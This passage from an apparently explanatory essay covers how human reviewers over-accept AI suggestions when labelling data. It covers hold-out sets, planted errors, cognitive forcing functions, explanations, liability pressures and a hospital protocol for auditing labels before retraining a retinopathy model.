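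The undercorrection rate is hard to estimate with precision because it depends only on wrong suggestions. If graders accept 16 of 40 wrong suggestions, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of about 15 points either way.

Hiding a prediction can also leave patients worse off. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. As in the sepsis example, a model retrained on the records of treated women would underestimate the risk. The researchers propose leaving a random group of women unscored and retraining the model only on their records. A larger group makes the model more accurate but leaves more women without a score to guide their treatment.

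Under simplifying assumptions, the total cost provably need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total cost is four times as high, so the cost per patient is halved. The method therefore suits a national health service better than a small hospital. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that using hold-out sets without patients' informed consent could damage trust in the health system.

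Labeling images seldom requires this sacrifice. Whether a photograph shows retinopathy doesn't depend on whether the doctor saw the AI's output, so the patient's doctor can use the AI as usual while someone else labels the same photograph without it.

### Planting known errors

A project can also plant errors among the suggestions and count how many the reviewers catch. Several experiments described earlier measured undercorrection this way. Planted errors may not make reviewers more careful, though. In the emissions experiment, workers who began with three wrong suggestions treated later ones much as workers who began with three right ones did. The project may need to tell reviewers which errors they missed.

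The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A test made only of simple slips would have overstated the accuracy of the emissions workers, who missed most of the subtler errors. Two tests of AI systems that review scientific papers suggest how to design a better test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four types of error at three levels of severity. It put only four errors in each altered copy of a paper, so that the copy still resembled a normal paper, and used a clean copy to check for false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People also find omissions hard to notice, so a test for human reviewers should include some.

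The model's past mistakes, once specialists have corrected them, are a good source of realistic errors to plant. If a project plants an error in one of every 50 suggestions, a reviewer who checks 500 cases a week will see 100 planted errors in ten weeks, enough to estimate the reviewer's undercorrection rate to within about ten points. In a hospital, planted errors belong in practice sessions with old cases, where they can't affect a patient's care.

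### Making people stop and think

A project can show each suggestion beside an empty field and have reviewers enter an answer even when they agree, so that accepting a suggestion takes as much effort as correcting it. This could plausibly reduce anchoring, but it is unproven. Beck and colleagues tested the opposite change, which made correction harder. Berzak and colleagues made reviewers delete a mark to approve each line, but didn't compare this with ordinary approval. The extra work also falls mostly on suggestions that are right, and three more seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds 50 minutes. Reviewers could also start copying suggestions as automatically as they would click to accept them.

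Another approach is to delay the suggestion or ask a question about it. Psychologists call these interventions cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked online workers which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait, or click to request the suggestion.

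| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions undid a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions. They barely changed overall accuracy, so they must also have reduced how much workers benefited from correct suggestions.

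The wording of a prompt also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these reduced overreliance less, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which prompts work. The researchers warn that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or even harmful.

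*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. When a forcing function is a question that appears on every case, reviewers can easily start to answer it without thinking. It seems sensible to ask such questions only in cases where an error would do the most harm.

### Explanations and uncertainty

An explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong suggestion, or it could make the suggestion more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

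Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time, while those who saw only a diagnosis followed it 25.0% to 30.6% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues' own figures therefore don't show that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the AI's errors, although they conclude that it did.

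More accurate advice probably explains part of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where all versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

The ranked list was riskier, since radiologists followed its first entry 63% to 80% of the time when that entry was wrong. This conflicts with the earlier retinopathy example, in which a smaller second score led three doctors to the right grade. Doctors may doubt a bare score more readily than five diagnoses that each come with a plausible reason, but neither study tested this.

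A more direct procedure is to tell reviewers when to distrust the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes mammography software that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Sensitivity with this software was 93% or 95% (the article gives both), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The overall AUC did not differ significantly, so some of the gain may come from radiologists calling more mammograms suspicious. The software also can't warn about errors in the predictions it labels reliable, which reviewers are most likely to accept.

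### Choosing and training reviewers

Experienced clinicians are better at resisting wrong suggestions, and so were emissions workers who were sceptical of AI. But choosing sceptics helps only if the system is wrong often enough. Suppose a sceptic accepts 20% of wrong suggestions and wrongly changes 6% of right ones, while a more trusting reviewer accepts 40% and wrongly changes 2%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 7.4% of the sceptic's final labels are wrong, compared with 5.8% of the other reviewer's. The sceptic does better only if the system is wrong more than about 17% of the time. A project should therefore test candidate reviewers on right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

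Training has a mixed record. Physicians still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output after a 20-hour course, though they might have done worse without it. A short warm-up can reduce a different kind of anchoring, in which people rating a series of customer reviews tend to use the first few as a reference point for the rest. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) found that starting with three carefully chosen reviews substantially reduced the average error on the next 15, and worked better than starting with three random ones. Because the anchors were earlier reviews, this doesn't show that a warm-up protects people from anchoring on AI suggestions.

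### Second opinions from experts and from AI

Specialists can cover more cases if they review only those on which the AI and a first reader disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* compared this approach with having two people read every eye photograph. When the AI replaced one of the two readers and an arbitrator settled disagreements, people had far fewer photographs to read, and accuracy was comparable in some settings.

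The arrangement works much better if the first reader hasn't seen the AI's answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs with yes-or-no labels, the AI is wrong on 100 and graders working alone are wrong on 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the graders and the AI disagree on 164 photographs, and only eight of the AI's errors never reach the specialist. If the graders see the AI's suggestions and accept 40% of the wrong ones, only 78 photographs go to the specialist, but 40 of the AI's errors are missed. The second arrangement looks more efficient because the specialist doesn't see the errors that the graders accepted.

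Specialists should therefore also check a random sample of agreements. Gao and colleagues had about one agreement relabelled for every two disagreements. Anyone estimating accuracy from such a sample has to weight it. If specialists check every disagreement but only a tenth of the agreements, each checked agreement should count ten times.

A second AI can criticise a label or draft before the reviewer approves it. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists rated a model's explanations of errors in reports at 4.57 out of 5. Explanations of factual slips, such as confusing left and right, scored slightly higher (4.63) than explanations of interpretive errors, such as omissions (4.49). These ratings don't show that reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they saw the explanations.

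Several critics should catch more errors than a single critic. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, which waste reviewers' time and can lead them to change correct labels to wrong ones. Using a different model from the one that suggested the label probably helps too, because the two would share fewer blind spots. Reviewers can also anchor on the critique, and a critic that sees the proposed label can anchor on that label, as Kapetanovic and colleagues found. The critic should therefore assess the case before it sees the label.

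### When disagreeing carries legal risk

Reviewers also respond to the consequences they might face later. *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein and colleagues, Nature Health, March 2026) examines one of these, legal liability. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers asked 282 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on this 22-point gap is about 11 points.

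Judging before seeing the AI's output may therefore offer some legal protection even where it doesn't improve the diagnosis. But most jurors still faulted the radiologist who read twice. The AI was right in both versions, and according to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses something.

Earlier mock trials suggested that disagreeing with AI is legally risky for doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist had dismissed the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, and 78.7% did so in a similar lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to do so when the AI had also found nothing, or when they learned how often the AI made errors.

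The risk extends beyond American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose of chemotherapy, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. German physicians, who act as expert witnesses in such cases, rated rejecting it 5.31 out of 7 on average and accepting it 6.03. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, participants found accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. Most suggestions in routine work are conventional, so reviewers will often face the first situation.

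A simple calculation shows how liability can raise acceptance. A radiologist who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should dismiss an AI's flag only if the chance that the finding is real is below

cost of a needless follow-up / (cost of a needless follow-up + cost of a missed finding)

If a missed finding is nine times as bad for the radiologist as a needless follow-up, the threshold for accepting a flag is 1/10, or 10%. If a flag on the record makes a miss twice as bad, the threshold drops to 1/19, or about 5%. The radiologist will then accept a flag with a 7% chance of being right, and will label a finding "present" while considering it 93% likely to be absent.

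Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws might not make it safer to disagree with the AI. If they covered only errors that came from the AI, following a wrong suggestion would become less risky, but overruling a right one would be as risky as before. For labels, it is more useful to record what radiologists believe separately from what they order, and to get some labels from people who aren't responsible for the patient.

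### A protocol for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to retrain its retinopathy model on 10,000 photographs that its clinicians have reviewed. The labels record whether each photograph shows moderate-or-worse disease. As before, the model is wrong 10% of the time, and clinicians accept 40% of its wrong suggestions and spoil 2% of its right ones. The hospital could divide the photographs like this:

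| Photographs | Number | Who labels them without seeing earlier answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, clinician judges first | 400 | Two specialists | Audit and testing |
| Random sample, suggestion visible from the start | 400 | Two specialists | Audit and training |
| Others on which the clinician changed the suggestion | About 718 | One specialist | Training |
| Random 5% of the other accepted suggestions | About 424 | One specialist | Checking and training |
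| Remaining accepted suggestions | About 8,058 | Nobody | Training only if they help |

For the first 400 photographs, the clinician enters a grade before the software shows its suggestion. The clinician can then revise the grade, so the patient still benefits from the AI. The audit compares the clinicians' first grades on these photographs with their reviewed grades on the second 400, using the specialists' labels to determine which grades were right. Clinicians may take less care over a first grade when they know a suggestion is coming, which would make the suggestions look more influential than they are.

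The specialists have no part in the patients' care. They receive the photographs in one shuffled queue, so they can't guess which ones the clinicians had changed. If the two specialists in the audit disagree, they exchange anonymous comments for up to two rounds, and a third specialist decides any case they haven't resolved. If only one specialist has labelled a photograph and disagrees with the clinician's grade, a second labels it too, and the two settle any difference the same way. Specialists can also mark a photograph as unreadable. If they find disease that the clinician missed, the hospital tells the patient's doctor at once.

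If each specialist is wrong on 8% of photographs, this takes about 3,100 readings per update. At a minute each, that is around 52 hours of specialist time, not counting discussions. This is worthwhile even for the photographs that clinicians corrected, because about 23% of their changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

For every photograph, the hospital logs:

- the model version, its suggestion and confidence score, and when the suggestion appeared on the screen
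- the clinician's first answer, if there was one, and final answer
- the reason for any change, such as a missed finding, information from the patient's record or legal caution
- each specialist's answer before and after discussion
- any treatment that followed

The log should include the time spent, though this is a weak guide to accuracy. In the emissions experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

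About 4.3% of the 8,058 unchecked labels will be wrong, all repeating the current model's errors. The hospital can train one model with these labels and one without, then compare them on the 400 test photographs. No photograph of a patient in the test set should appear in the training data. With only 400 photographs, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the hospital should add a new random sample at each update and keep the old ones. It should leave out the unchecked labels until they produce a clear improvement. It should also reject any new model that does worse than the current one on the test photographs, even if the new model scores well against the reviewed labels.
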